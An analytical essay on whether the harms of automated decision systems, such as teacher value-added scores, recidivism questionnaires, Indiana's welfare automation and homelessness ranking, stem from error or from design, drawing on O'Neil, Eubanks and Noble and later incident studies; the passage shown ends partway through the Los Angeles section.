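# Failure or design: where O'Neil, Eubanks and Noble located the harm of automated decision systems

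## Three books and two ways a decision system can do harm

Automated decision systems are computer programs that score, rank or sort people, or choose what information people see. Lenders, employers, courts, welfare offices and search companies use them. Some learn from data, while others apply a formula or checklist that somebody wrote by hand. Three American authors published books that shaped public criticism of these systems: Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) and Safiya Umoja Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). Much of the software in these books did what its owners wanted, although readers often remember the books as warnings about faulty software.

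O'Neil has a doctorate in mathematics from Harvard and worked as a hedge-fund analyst. She left finance after the housing crash and joined the Occupy Wall Street protests, according to a December 2016 interview in the Los Angeles Times. Her book covers schools, courts, workplaces and advertising. She calls a model a "weapon of math destruction" (WMD) if it is opaque, used at scale and damaging to the people it scores.

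Eubanks, a political scientist, spent two decades in the welfare-rights and community-technology movements. She told Jon Lebkowsky and Ari Davidow (2018), in the online discussion *Virginia Eubanks, Automating Inequality*, that her interest began with a conversation in Troy, New York, in 2000 with a young mother on public assistance. The woman explained that her caseworker used the purchase records from her benefits card to follow her movements, and warned that the middle class would be next. *Automating Inequality* investigates welfare eligibility in Indiana, housing for homeless people in Los Angeles and the scoring of child-neglect calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Eubanks uses the term "digital poorhouse" for the databases, eligibility systems and risk models that sort and monitor people who seek public aid.

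Noble came to information science after twelve years in marketing and advertising, where she helped companies sell to Black and Latino customers. Her book is mostly about Google's search engine. She uses the term "algorithmic oppression" for the racism and sexism she argues are built into search engines and similar systems.

All three argued against the idea that a decision is neutral because a computer made it. O'Neil called models "opinions embedded in mathematics." Noble wrote that people take terms like "big data" and "algorithm" to be neutral or objective when they are anything but. Eubanks complained that we treat new technology like the monolith in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as if it had arrived without a history. These arguments don't imply that human judgement is always better. O'Neil told the Los Angeles Times that an audit could find an algorithm racist and still find it an improvement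 on what came before. She objected that people assume the improvement without checking.

The books agree less on where the harm comes from. One participant in Lebkowsky and Davidow's discussion thought O'Neil wrote about bad technique in handling data and Eubanks about technology as a tool, and an excuse, for antisocial agendas. This distinction oversimplifies O'Neil, who also attacks advertising systems that found vulnerable customers very efficiently. It also slightly oversimplifies Eubanks, who replied that she wanted to show how bad outcomes, "even when they are not intentional", are predictable.

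### What "does it work?" leaves open

Whether a system works depends on what counts as working, which is hard to define. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) considers the obvious definitions and finds problems with each. Fitness for the intended use is inadequate because some intended uses are impossible, and a system can meet its seller's claims only because the seller chose a specification too weak for the problem. "Meeting stakeholder expectations" is too broad, since it covers nearly every ethical complaint.

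The question of failure or design conflates a system's stated aim, its measured target and its effect on the person judged. The *stated aim* is what the people who run the system say it is for, such as finding weak teachers. The *measured target* is the quantity that determines the system's score or its operator's pay, such as test-score gains, call times or clicks. The two diverge partly because aims are hard to observe. No database records child abuse as such, so a model's builders may have it predict foster placement instead. Foster placement is then a *proxy*, something measurable used in place of what one wants to know. The effect on the person judged can be bad even when the aim and target coincide and the score is correct.

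A hypothetical lender tells the public that its model finds people who can afford a loan, but it pays the team behind the model according to income per loan. A thousand people apply, and there is money for 300 loans. Of the applicants, 500 would repay on time, each bringing in $50 of interest. Another 400 would fall behind, extend the loan repeatedly, and clear it only after paying $200 in interest and fees. The remaining 100 would default. A model that predicted income perfectly would choose 300 people from the group that falls behind and earn $60,000. A model that predicted comfortable repayment perfectly would choose 300 people who repay on time and earn $15,000. The income model would score perfectly on the measured target, even though all 300 of its approvals would be wrong by the lender's stated aim.

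One test of a harm is whether it would remain if the system made no mistakes. *Harm by error* is harm that would stop if the system accurately did its stated aim. *Harm by design* is harm that would remain if the system accurately did what its makers built it to do, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The fees in the example are harm by design, since better data would only pick out the struggling borrowers more reliably. But they also fit the definition of harm by error, because they would stop if the lender pursued its stated aim. This overlap occurs whenever the target differs from the aim, and it means applying the test twice, first counting misses against the target as mistakes and then misses against the aim. If the two answers differ, the fault is in the choice of target, and debugging the model won't fix it.

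Suppose the lender now lends only to people who can afford it. A clerical mix-up puts a stranger's default in the file of one of the best-placed applicants, and the model turns her down. This is harm by error, but it is also a mixed case, because the lender has no reason to correct the error. With 500 people qualified for 300 loans, the lender gives the money to somebody else and earns the same $50, while tracing the mix-up would take an hour of staff time and bring in nothing. The rejection may even come to look like a good prediction if the woman borrows elsewhere at a worse rate, misses a payment, and ends up with a bad record of her own. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output helps to produce the facts that later seem to confirm it.

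Raji and colleagues recount a similar British case. In 2014 the BBC exposed cheating on English tests taken by international students. The testing company ETS then used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else, and it classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to validate these results but began cancelling visas anyway. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Of 12,500 people who appealed their immigration decisions, 3,600 won. In using the software, the ministry put catching cheats ahead of protecting the innocent, though nobody has shown that ETS tuned it to do so. The harm from a false accusation fell mainly on the student.

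### Whether to repair a system or drop it

Raji and colleagues mainly criticized other critics. They argued that scholars and lawmakers debate the fairness, transparency or misuse of deployed systems while taking for granted that the systems do their task. Audits of hiring software, for example, check whether different groups pass at similar rates but rarely check whether the software can identify good employees. The historian Lee Vinsel calls criticism that relies on the seller's hype "criti-hype", and Raji and colleagues found it throughout AI policy. To show what critics miss by assuming this, they took 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 from a public repository of more than 800 and sorted the failures into four classes.

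| Class | What goes wrong | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Nothing observable bears on the question, or the necessary data do not exist | Software that claims to read criminality from a face; predictive policing, which lacks accurate records of when and where crimes occur |
| Engineering failures | Poor design, careless execution or missing safeguards | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, whose builders had to discard two-thirds of their records |
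| Post-deployment failures | Conditions, attackers or users differ from what the developers planned for | Las Vegas police ran "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of one year's facial-recognition searches |
| Communication failures | Sellers overstate or misdescribe what the product can do | Amazon promoted face matching to police with confidence thresholds of 80% or 85%, then told critics that police should use 95% or 99% |

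This approach appeals partly for legal reasons. A regulator has to weigh a working product's benefits against its costs, but if the product doesn't work, ordinary law on deceptive selling, defective products and warranties already applies: "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find." The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted the taxonomy and applied it to general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots.

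However, we cannot use the 283 cases to estimate how common failure is, because Raji and colleagues kept only cases in which a failure had caused the harm. Calling a system a failure can also obscure its purpose. Raji and colleagues list Indiana's welfare automation, one of Eubanks's cases, under communication failures, as a system whose promoters oversold it. Betsy Schwartz, a participant in Lebkowsky and Davidow's discussion, thought that apart from its bugs, the technology was doing its intended job of "reducing the headcount and cost of public services."

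Critics who suspect that sort of purpose will want more than repairs. In *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, published by the LPE Project in 2019, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale described the disagreement as two successive waves of research and activism. The first wave wanted to improve existing systems, and the second asked whether anyone should use them at all and, if so, who should govern them. In facial recognition, first-wave researchers showed that many systems identify minority faces badly, and they pressed for equal accuracy. Second-wave critics answered that if police and governments use the technology for oppression, equal accuracy only extends the oppression more evenly. Pasquale's example from finance closely resembles the invented lender. Phone-loan apps in Kenya gave credit to people whom banks had left out, at a cost that sometimes reached 100% a year.

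Pasquale thought the two waves were largely complementary for the time being, because the second wave slows deployment and so gives the first wave more time to make repairs. He did expect clashes, for instance over adding more minority faces to facial recognition databases. In *Odd Numbers*, published in Real Life, he admits that he too had asked too little in the past, dwelling on narrowly legal questions such as how to reform Uber's rating of drivers. In a passage that Laura Kalbag quotes on her website, he puts Noble and Eubanks at the centre of future debate.

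The first and second waves don't divide cleanly into harm by error and harm by design. A system built for an impossible task does harm by error, and the only remedy is to stop using it.

### What the incident records can show

More recent studies have tried to count incidents by cause. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 reported incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They started from the taxonomy of Raji and colleagues but had to extend it because so many incidents involved no engineering failure. They counted 301 failures related to use, 198 of them malicious, and 118 from development and evaluation, such as invented facts. Most of the people harmed had not used the system themselves. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident timeline*, which relies on machine classification of voluntary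 reports, the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share attributed to deliberate human action rose every year.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count, with 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. It classifies 43% under malicious actors and misuse and 13% under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. Errors also appear in other categories, so 13% is not the share of harm caused by error. The codebook has a label for harm that arises while people use a system for its intended purpose, but that label doesn't separate error from design, because it covers harm from "errors, bias or design" alike. A wrongful benefit denial and an accurate score that steers someone into debt would both get it.

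None of these figures gives the ratio of harm by error to harm by design in systems that judge people. Much of the growth in malicious use comes from deepfakes and scams, not from systems that decide who gets a loan or benefits. Incident records are probably also biased towards error. Li and colleagues point out that the databases they used define an incident as a single event, so harm that builds up slowly tends not to appear. A false arrest is also more likely to make the news than four hundred people paying the fees in their contracts.

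Even a well-documented incident can be hard to classify. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children and found that harm was associated with misuse, weak governance and the deployment setting more often than with model defects. They treat this finding as provisional because their coders agreed only moderately about failure types. In one case, a weapons detector at a Baltimore-area high school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. They coded this as a reliability failure, but they also observe that the model's error was ordinary and that the severity came from the school's procedure, which had no step for a person to confirm the alarm before armed police arrived.

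The distinction also matters to a long-running dispute over which dangers of AI deserve attention first. Kate Crawford, a scholar of technology and society, argued in the New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016) that worry about superintelligent machines was "a distraction from the very real problems" of the time, such as discrimination built into machine learning. Raji and colleagues added in 2022 that the fear of AI working too well assumes that it works at all. On this view, present harms come from systems that are too weak, and the feared future harms from systems that are too capable. Recent incident studies still start from this divide. Jiao and colleagues contrast long-range catastrophic concerns with harms to children that are already measurable. Li and colleagues see less of a conflict, granting that some work on existential risk is essential and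 arguing that present harms can accumulate into graver ones, such as harm to democracy. The 2022 argument's factual claim is dated, since AI systems have become far more capable. Its account of present harms also overlooks harm by design, which has never depended on a system being weak. The invented lender's model does harm by hitting its target exactly, because the target misstates the aim. People who fear highly capable AI call this a misspecified objective.

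## O'Neil: faulty teacher scores and profitable targeting

In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), O'Neil applies her three tests of opacity, scale and damage loosely, counting some small models as WMDs because she expects them to spread. The tests don't include inaccuracy, so a model that is right about everybody can still be a WMD. In late 2016 she told the Los Angeles Times that political polls qualify, partly because people who expect their candidate to win may not bother to vote. She wanted pollsters to stop polling rather than make their polls more accurate.

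Accuracy matters in O'Neil's account of a healthy model, and her example is baseball. The statistics are public and record what decides games, such as balls, strikes and hits, so analysts rarely need proxies. From April to October, analysts can use the results of twelve or thirteen games a day to find their errors. If they expect right-handed batters to hit a certain left-handed pitcher and he keeps getting them out, they look for the reason and change the model. The players also share the model's objective, which is to win.

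### How Washington scored its teachers

O'Neil contrasts baseball with the public schools of Washington, D.C., where in 2007 only 8% of eighth graders performed at grade level in maths. In 2009 the schools chancellor, Michelle Rhee, introduced an evaluation system called IMPACT to find and remove weak teachers. For some teachers, part of the evaluation came from a *value-added model*, which estimates a teacher's effect from the gap between pupils' predicted and actual test scores. The consultancy Mathematica Policy Research built the model.

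The value-added model starts with a pupil's test score from the previous year, adjusts for circumstances such as poverty or a learning disability, and predicts this year's score. If the prediction is 60 points and the pupil gets 55, the teacher gets minus five. The average gap across the class, after further statistical adjustment, is the teacher's value-added score. In 2011 this score made up half of the evaluation for teachers who had one, and classroom observations and other measures made up the rest.

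That July the district moved to dismiss 206 teachers, 5% of its teaching force. Sawchuk (2011), in *D.C. Evaluations Target Hundreds for Firing or Bonuses*, reported that 65 of them had the lowest rating, "ineffective", while 141 had the next lowest, "minimally effective", and hadn't improved enough in a year. Another 663 teachers qualified for bonuses or raises. O'Neil objected that the district had no way to learn whether it had fired the right people, and that once they were gone, their absence looked like evidence that the system worked.

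Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher in her second year at MacFarland Middle School, was one of the 206. One evaluation called her "one of the best teachers I've ever come into contact with." Her value-added score was very low, and she suspected that the predictions were at fault. Many of her pupils came from Barnard Elementary School, where 29% of pupils had reached an advanced reading level, five times the district average. Yet many of them struggled to read simple sentences when they arrived in her class. Newspaper investigations later found high rates of erasures on the tests at 41 schools, including Barnard, which suggested that adults had corrected the answers. Low scores put the adults' jobs at risk, and high scores could bring a bonus of up to $8,000.

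If a pupil who could honestly score 50 arrives with a doctored 70, the model predicts 70 again. Even if she learns a lot and scores 60, her new teacher loses ten points, with no penalty for whoever changed the answers. Jason Kamras, a district administrator, called the erasures "suggestive" but thought the evidence inconclusive, and said the district had treated Wysocki fairly. Wysocki found a job within days at a school in an affluent part of northern Virginia.

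Her dismissal looks like harm by error, because an accurate measure of her teaching would have spared her. But if her suspicion was right, the system's incentives helped cause the error by giving other teachers a reason to falsify the data it relied on. *A close encounter with IMPACT*, by the National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), described milder gaming of the evaluations. Some teachers reported pressure to send difficult pupils out of the room or to change their planned lessons.

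In a reply to the book, Mathematica pointed out that only about 20% of D.C. teachers received a value-added score, and that the district later cut the score's weight from 50% to 35%. Because so few teachers had scores, O'Neil was wrong to say that Mathematica's scoring system tagged Wysocki and 205 others as failures. If teachers with value-added scores were no more likely than their colleagues to lose their jobs, only about 40 of the 206 had one.

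Mathematica also denied that the model lacked feedback, arguing that district leaders would notice if value-added scores consistently clashed with classroom observations. That is a reasonable check on the model as a whole, but it doesn't protect an individual teacher. The district fired Wysocki even though her score clashed with her reviews.

O'Neil also overstates the model's secrecy. She calls it "a fiercely guarded corporate secret", but Mathematica pointed to five public technical reports covering 2010 to 2014. Teachers still had trouble getting an explanation. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, pressed Kamras for details for months before he told her to wait for a forthcoming technical report. O'Neil's claim that "you cannot appeal to a WMD" is also too strong. At least one teacher fired as "ineffective" won a fight with the district, as the National Education Policy Center reported in *Fired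 "Ineffective" Teacher Wins Battle with DC Public Schools*.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged the district's use of a different company's value-added model. A federal magistrate judge let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He rejected their separate argument that the scores were too irrational for the district to use. The ruling supports O'Neil's criticism of opacity but did not decide whether value-added scores are accurate. The district later settled the case.

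### Whether 25 pupils are too few

O'Neil calls it "statistically unsound, even laughable" to judge a teacher on the results of 25 or 30 pupils. We can test this by calculating the *reliability* of a score, meaning the share of the variation in teachers' scores that reflects real differences between teachers:

reliability = teacher variance / (teacher variance + pupil variance / n)

Here n is the number of pupils, and pupil variance measures how much pupils' scores differ from their predicted scores for reasons unrelated to the teacher. It is divided by n because individual luck averages out over a class. For elementary-school maths, economists typically estimate the standard deviation of teachers' effects at about 0.15 and that of pupils' differences from their predicted scores at about 0.5, both in units of the standard deviation of test scores. Squaring them gives variances of 0.0225 and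 0.25. With 25 pupils, reliability is 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.01), or 0.69, which is imperfect but hardly laughable.

The formula gives too high a result, though, because it assumes that each pupil's luck is independent. A disruptive classmate, a noisy test day or a batch of doctored scores affects many pupils at once. If this shared luck varied as much between classes as teaching does, it would add another 0.0225 to the denominator.

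| Pupils in the class | Reliability if luck is independent | Reliability with shared luck added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The size of the shared luck is an assumption, but the table shows why class size is only part of the problem. Even a thousand pupils wouldn't have protected Wysocki if they had all arrived with inflated scores. Extra years help more, because each one brings a new class. *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, an article on Mathematica's own website, puts the error rate for comparing a teacher with the average at about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three.

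These errors matter most when a district fires its lowest-scoring teachers. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a district dismisses the lowest 5% on value-added alone. At a reliability of 0.69, about half of those dismissed are truly in the bottom 5%, and almost all the others are still below average. At a reliability of 0.41, only about a third are truly in the bottom 5%, and roughly one in twenty is better than the average teacher.

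A reliable score can also be biased, since it can be consistently wrong. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, cites a finding that pupils' fifth-grade teachers were good predictors of their fourth-grade scores. A teacher can't affect results from the year before, so the model's estimates must have reflected something else, such as how schools assign pupils to classes. Economists who studied how results changed when teachers moved schools have since found the scores fairly accurate on average, but this bias is still disputed.

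### Comparing the scores with what came before

In *Cathy O'Neil's Weapons of Math Destruction*, the blogger Jason Collins (2017) accepts her case against the teacher scores and even calls them "little better than random", which is harsher than the calculation supports. His main objection is that she dwells on the errors of algorithms and says little about the errors of the people they replace. Washington's old system, for example, identified hardly any weak teachers. Before IMPACT, according to NCTQ, evaluators rated 0.2% of teachers "ineffective" and about another 5% below expectations. Under IMPACT, 19% fell into the bottom two ratings, though that doesn't prove IMPACT identified the right teachers.

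Dee and Wyckoff (2015), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, studied the effect of the threat of dismissal by comparing teachers just above and below a rating cutoff, who should be similar except that some face the threat. The threat raised voluntary departures among low performers by 11 percentage points, and those who stayed improved by 0.27 of a standard deviation of teacher performance. The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal reviewer of education research, had found that a 2013 draft fell short of its standards because it lacked information on attrition and on how similar the groups were at the start. The study also measured performance by IMPACT's own ratings, so it can't establish that those ratings capture good teaching. A D.C. teacher raised the same problem with Sawchuk in 2011, asking, "The scores have gotten better, but does that mean the teachers have gotten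 better?"

Adnot, Dee and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS*, came closer to the check O'Neil said was missing by examining pupils' results after teachers left. When low-rated teachers departed, achievement rose by 0.14 standard deviations in reading and 0.21 in maths. When other teachers left, it typically fell, though not by a statistically significant amount. So the low-rated teachers were, on average, worse at raising test scores than their replacements. This is good evidence that IMPACT did not pick people at random, but individual dismissals could still have been unjust. Test scores also don't measure the work O'Neil says the model ignored, such as helping pupils with personal and family problems.

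The gains didn't spread when other places adopted similar policies. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) used the staggered timing of evaluation reforms in 44 states and Washington, D.C., to estimate their effects, and found no average improvement in achievement. The version published in 2025 rules out average gains as small as 0.017 standard deviations. The Hechinger Report noted that results improved in about half a dozen states and fell in another half-dozen.

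The national result is weak evidence about Washington, because most places never applied the policy as strictly. Across the country, evaluators rated fewer than 1% of teachers unsatisfactory, and districts rarely dismissed anyone for poor performance. Even so, Bleiberg and colleagues found that the reforms reduced teachers' job satisfaction and sense of security without raising their pay. They estimate that public schools spend about $2 billion a year on teacher evaluation.

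### When the software is doing its job

A school district that uses a scoring system gains what O'Neil calls "a kind of political currency," the sense that it is fixing a problem, while a business gains money. O'Neil told the Los Angeles Times that for-profit colleges found vulnerable single Black mothers through the kind of tailored advertising she had worked on, promised them a better life, and left them with debt and a useless education.

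Schrag (2017), in *Review of Weapons of math destruction*, summarizes O'Neil's account of how the colleges search large datasets for each prospect's weakness and aim the sales pitch at it, sometimes with fabricated job-placement figures. By O'Neil's numbers, the parent company of the University of Phoenix spent $2,225 per student on marketing and $892 on instruction, while Portland Community College in Oregon spent about $72 on marketing and $5,993 on instruction.

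O'Neil says much the same about firms that use statistical systems to find and manipulate desperate borrowers: "The software is doing its job." The harm is part of the design, as it is with the invented lender's fees.

She connects these cases to faulty scores by arguing that profit becomes a proxy for truth. Companies correct mistakes that cost them money. If Amazon started recommending lawn-care books to teenage girls, clicks would drop and its engineers would fix the problem. But an employer who rejects applicants with poor credit never finds out how many good workers it turned away. The rejected applicants may stay unemployed and fall further behind on their bills, which lowers their credit scores again. As long as revenue grows, the employer has little reason to look for such errors.

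This explains why a profitable system can stay inaccurate, but it fits predatory advertising less well. A payday lender that wants profit isn't confusing profit with anything else, and its model may contain no error to correct.

Collins similarly distinguishes "botched math" from math that works well for its user at other people's expense. He also thinks O'Neil overlooks the people who benefit. One of her examples is ZestFinance, a payday lender that looks for signs of creditworthiness such as correct capitalization on the application form. O'Neil objects that people who spell badly, who are often poor, pay more. Collins replies that the company typically charges 60% less than the industry standard, so even those borrowers probably pay less than they would elsewhere.

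Car insurance is harder to judge. In Florida, drivers with clean records but poor credit paid on average $1,552 more than drivers with excellent credit and a drunk-driving conviction. Collins says credit scores help to predict both driving risk and how customers react to a price rise. Nobody can tell how much of the $1,552 reflects the cost of insuring these drivers and how much reflects what the insurer could get away with charging. Better risk data would correct any error in the estimated cost, but it wouldn't stop the insurer from charging more than that cost.

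### A prison score she would reject even if it were accurate

The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) is a 1995 questionnaire for estimating whether a convicted person will reoffend. O'Neil found it in use in at least 24 states. It asks about previous convictions, but also about a prisoner's first involvement with the police and whether friends and relatives have criminal records. Answers that correlate strongly with reoffending earn more points, and the total puts the person in a low, medium or high risk group. Rhode Island used the result to choose prisoners for programmes meant to prevent reoffending. Judges in Idaho and Colorado used it to guide sentences.

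O'Neil grants that recidivism models make sentencing more consistent and less subject to a judge's moods. She objects that a court should judge people by what they do, not by where they grew up. The questionnaire doesn't ask about race, but it does ask about police contact, which depends heavily on race. In New York City, Black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 were 4.7% of the population and 40.6% of the people police stopped and frisked, and more than 90% of those stopped were innocent. Questions about police contact may well help predict who returns to prison, but O'Neil still thinks "any weight above zero is unreasonable."

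O'Neil argues that if a prosecutor brought up a defendant's neighbourhood or his brother's criminal record, the defence would object and a serious judge would sustain the objection. Collins answers that this confuses two stages of a trial. Courts exclude such facts when deciding guilt, but they regularly hear about a defendant's upbringing and connections when deciding the sentence. If he is right, O'Neil is partly objecting to sentencing itself, and removing the questionnaire would leave much of what she objects to in place.

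Her second objection concerns a feedback loop. A man from a poor neighbourhood gets a high score, and a judge gives him a longer sentence. He spends more years among other criminals and comes home with a record that makes it harder to find work. If he then reoffends, the prediction looks correct, although the longer sentence may have contributed to his reoffending. Checking the model's predictions against later convictions can't rule this out. Researchers would need to compare people with similar scores who received different sentences. Even if they could isolate the effect of prison, Collins adds, a man who had already served the longer sentence would still carry the extra risk into his next assessment. The loop depends on how courts use the score, and it would be much weaker in Rhode Island, where a high score led to help.

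### Dropping some models and auditing others

Schrag quotes O'Neil's advice to forget about building tools to measure teachers' effectiveness "at least for the next decade or two", because the job is too complex and the available data are crude. He finds her criticism devastating but worries about relying on expert judgement instead, which psychologists have shown is also unreliable. He still leans towards her view, partly because algorithms tend to deny people the chance to confront whoever is judging them.

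O'Neil is more open to other models. She told the Los Angeles Times that a secret system used at scale must be obviously harmless, and one that could do serious damage must be transparent. She applied this rule to AURA, a model that Los Angeles was exploring to score children's risk of abuse. She said she was abused as a child and would have welcomed data-driven help. But somebody has to weigh the children a model might save against the parents it might wrongly punish, and she didn't think data scientists should make that choice. The same choice arises with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, another model built on proxies.

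In 2016 she founded a company, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), to test such systems for fairness. She planned to work mainly for the organizations that use them, under non-disclosure agreements and without publishing her findings. These audits could catch an error like the one Wysocki suspected, but the people being scored would know no more than before. The audits also depend on the system's owner wanting to know about the harm, and a lender that profits from finding desperate borrowers has little reason to ask. That December O'Neil had "zero clients". She expected companies to keep avoiding the question of harm until the law, a threat to their reputation or overwhelming public demand gave them a reason to address it.

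## Eubanks: wrongful denials and the sorting of the poor

*Automating Inequality* begins with the county poorhouses of the nineteenth century. The United States had more than 1,000 of them, and the one in Eubanks's home town of Troy stayed open until 1954. Eubanks told Lebkowsky and Davidow that people who entered gave up the right to vote and to marry, and often their children. Death rates reached 30% a year. Eubanks argues that the country chose to make public aid so frightening that only the most desperate would ask for it. She calls today's welfare software a "digital poorhouse," placing it in this tradition of judging who deserves help. Indiana's system fits the description best, whereas officials in Los Angeles and Allegheny County were trying to help the people their systems sorted.

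### Indiana's call centres

In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM and several partner companies to process applications for food stamps (SNAP), cash aid for families with children (TANF) and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Until then, each family had a caseworker in a county office. Under the contract, about 1,500 state employees moved to private call centres, and applicants applied online or by telephone. Software divided each case into tasks and put them in a statewide queue. Whoever was free took the next task, so callers spoke to a different person each time and nobody followed a case from beginning to end.

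The state hadn't digitized its old paperwork, so people already receiving benefits had to submit their documents again. They faxed these to a centre in Marion, which lost so many that advocates called it "the black hole in Marion", as Eubanks reported in The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?*. A lost page, a missing signature or a missed phone call could lead to the same letter, refusing benefits for "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility" without explaining what had gone wrong. In a 2013 blog post, Eubanks described a nun who lost her benefits because she was playing the church organ during her telephone interview, which she had repeatedly tried to reschedule.

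Omega Young got a letter in autumn 2008 telling her to renew her Medicaid. She called to say she couldn't make the appointment because she was in hospital with ovarian cancer. The state cut off her benefits anyway, for failure to cooperate. Eubanks says in NPR's *'Automating Inequality'* that Young could no longer afford her medication or rent, and lost her free transport to medical appointments. She died on March 1, 2009, and her appeal succeeded the next day.

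Indiana issued a million denials in three years, 54% more than in the previous three, according to Eubanks's article in Scientific American, *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*. This count alone doesn't measure the new system's effect, because the recession and the floods of 2008 also drove many more people to apply. Eubanks wrote in 2013 that applications had more than doubled. If that was true of the whole period, a 54% rise in denials would mean that the state refused a smaller share of applicants than before. The error rate, which is better evidence, rose from 5.9% to 19.4% between 2006 and 2008, mostly because of wrongful denials, according to the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Eubanks's book in SIAM News (2018).

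The strongest evidence comes from the system's staggered rollout, which reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008 before the state halted it. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) used records of nearly 3 million recipients to compare enrolment in these counties with enrolment in the 33 that kept the old system. The recession hit both groups, so its effect should mostly cancel out, provided that enrolment in the two groups would have moved in parallel without automation. The automated counties were poorer and more rural, but Wu and Meyer's checks supported this assumption.

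| Programme | How often recipients must renew | Fall in enrolment after one year |
|---|---|---|
| TANF (cash aid) | Every 6 months | 24% |
| SNAP (food stamps) | Every 6 to 12 months | 15% |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | 4% |

New enrolments fell by similar proportions in all three programmes. Most of the difference between them came from existing recipients dropping out, which happened most in the programme with the most frequent renewals. Four years after the state shut the system down, Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2% lower than in the others.

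The system screened out different people at each stage. Applicants who failed to get in were, on average, less needy than other applicants. Those who dropped out after enrolling were needier than other recipients, with lower previous incomes, less education and more disability. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute notes in its summary of the study that, overall, the people who remained on the rolls looked poorer than before. Judged by that average alone, the system might appear to direct aid to the people who needed it most. The study measures enrolment, not wrongful denials, so some of the people who left may not have been eligible. But a system that removed only ineligible people would be unlikely to remove the neediest recipients.

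### What Indiana paid for

The contract's stated aims included accurate and timely decisions and wider access to services. Eubanks writes that call-centre response time was a key performance indicator in the contract but the accuracy of decisions was not. The contract did include penalties for inaccurate processing, but they never took effect. Justice David (2016) explained in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* that they would apply only once the system was running in every county, and it never was. Heinrich and Malatesta (2022), in *Postmortem on a Public Sector Contract Collapse*, found that almost all the performance measures concerned process, such as hold times and office hours, and that the only outcome measured was how many families on aid took part in work.

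Under these targets, call-centre staff who had fallen behind sometimes recommended denying an application to make their work look timely, according to Eubanks, and told the applicant to reapply or appeal. The state, not IBM, paid for appeal hearings. The company had little reason to look for people it had wrongly turned away, which resembles O'Neil's account of uncorrected errors.

Governor Mitch Daniels cancelled the contract in 2009, calling the plan a "flawed concept that simply did not work out in practice." The Indiana Supreme Court found that IBM had materially breached the contract, and in 2019 it upheld $125 million in direct damages to the state (Indiana Courts, 2019). These judgments suggest that the system was botched, although the courts did not decide whether the state had wanted fewer people on welfare.

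There are reasons to think Indiana intended to shrink its welfare rolls. Daniels had promised to save $500 million over ten years by finding fraud and ineligible recipients, in addition to $500 million in administrative savings. Indiana's welfare caseload had fallen by only 6% in the decade after the national welfare reform of 1996, compared with 58% across the country. Florida and Texas had already tried similar systems with similar results, and Indiana extended its own to 47 more counties after serious problems in the first twelve. *How America Uses Digital Tools to Punish Its Poor*, a review in Pacific Standard, goes further and says the contract "all but required" fewer approvals, but Heinrich and Malatesta's account of the performance measures doesn't support this. The same administration also introduced a new health insurance programme for low-income residents in 2007, which is hard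 to reconcile with a simple plan to shrink the rolls.

Both readings are partly right. Young was entitled to her benefits, so losing them was harm by error. But better scanners and shorter queues wouldn't have prevented the loss, because she did reach someone and explain. The state had accepted a system that treated every lapse as the applicant's refusal to cooperate, and had removed the caseworkers who might have made an exception. Combined with the speed targets, this would have produced wrongful denials even if nobody in the governor's office wanted them.

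### Ranking people for homes that don't exist

In 2013, Los Angeles County began using a system called coordinated entry, which put homeless people on one shared list whichever service provider they contacted. A worker takes each person through a survey called the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), which produces a score from 1, for low risk, to 17, for very vulnerable. The system then tries to match the most vulnerable people with suitable housing. Eubanks accepts that this was better than the chaos before it, and she profiles a woman it helped greatly.

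In 2018 the area had 58,000 homeless people, three-quarters of them without any shelter. Eubanks quotes the lawyer Gary Blasi: "Homelessness is not a systems engineering problem, it's a carpentry problem." If twenty people need homes and there are only ten, better scores can change which ten people stay homeless, but not how many. In a review for Jotwell, an online law journal, Rebecca Tushnet cites the book's figure that Skid Row has lost more than 13,000 low-income homes since 1950, enough for everyone living on its streets.

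The shortage also makes the survey hard to answer. People who report too little trauma may rank too low for help, but the housing authority may reject people who seem too troubled to live alone. Some caseworkers tell clients to treat their interview at the authority like a court hearing.

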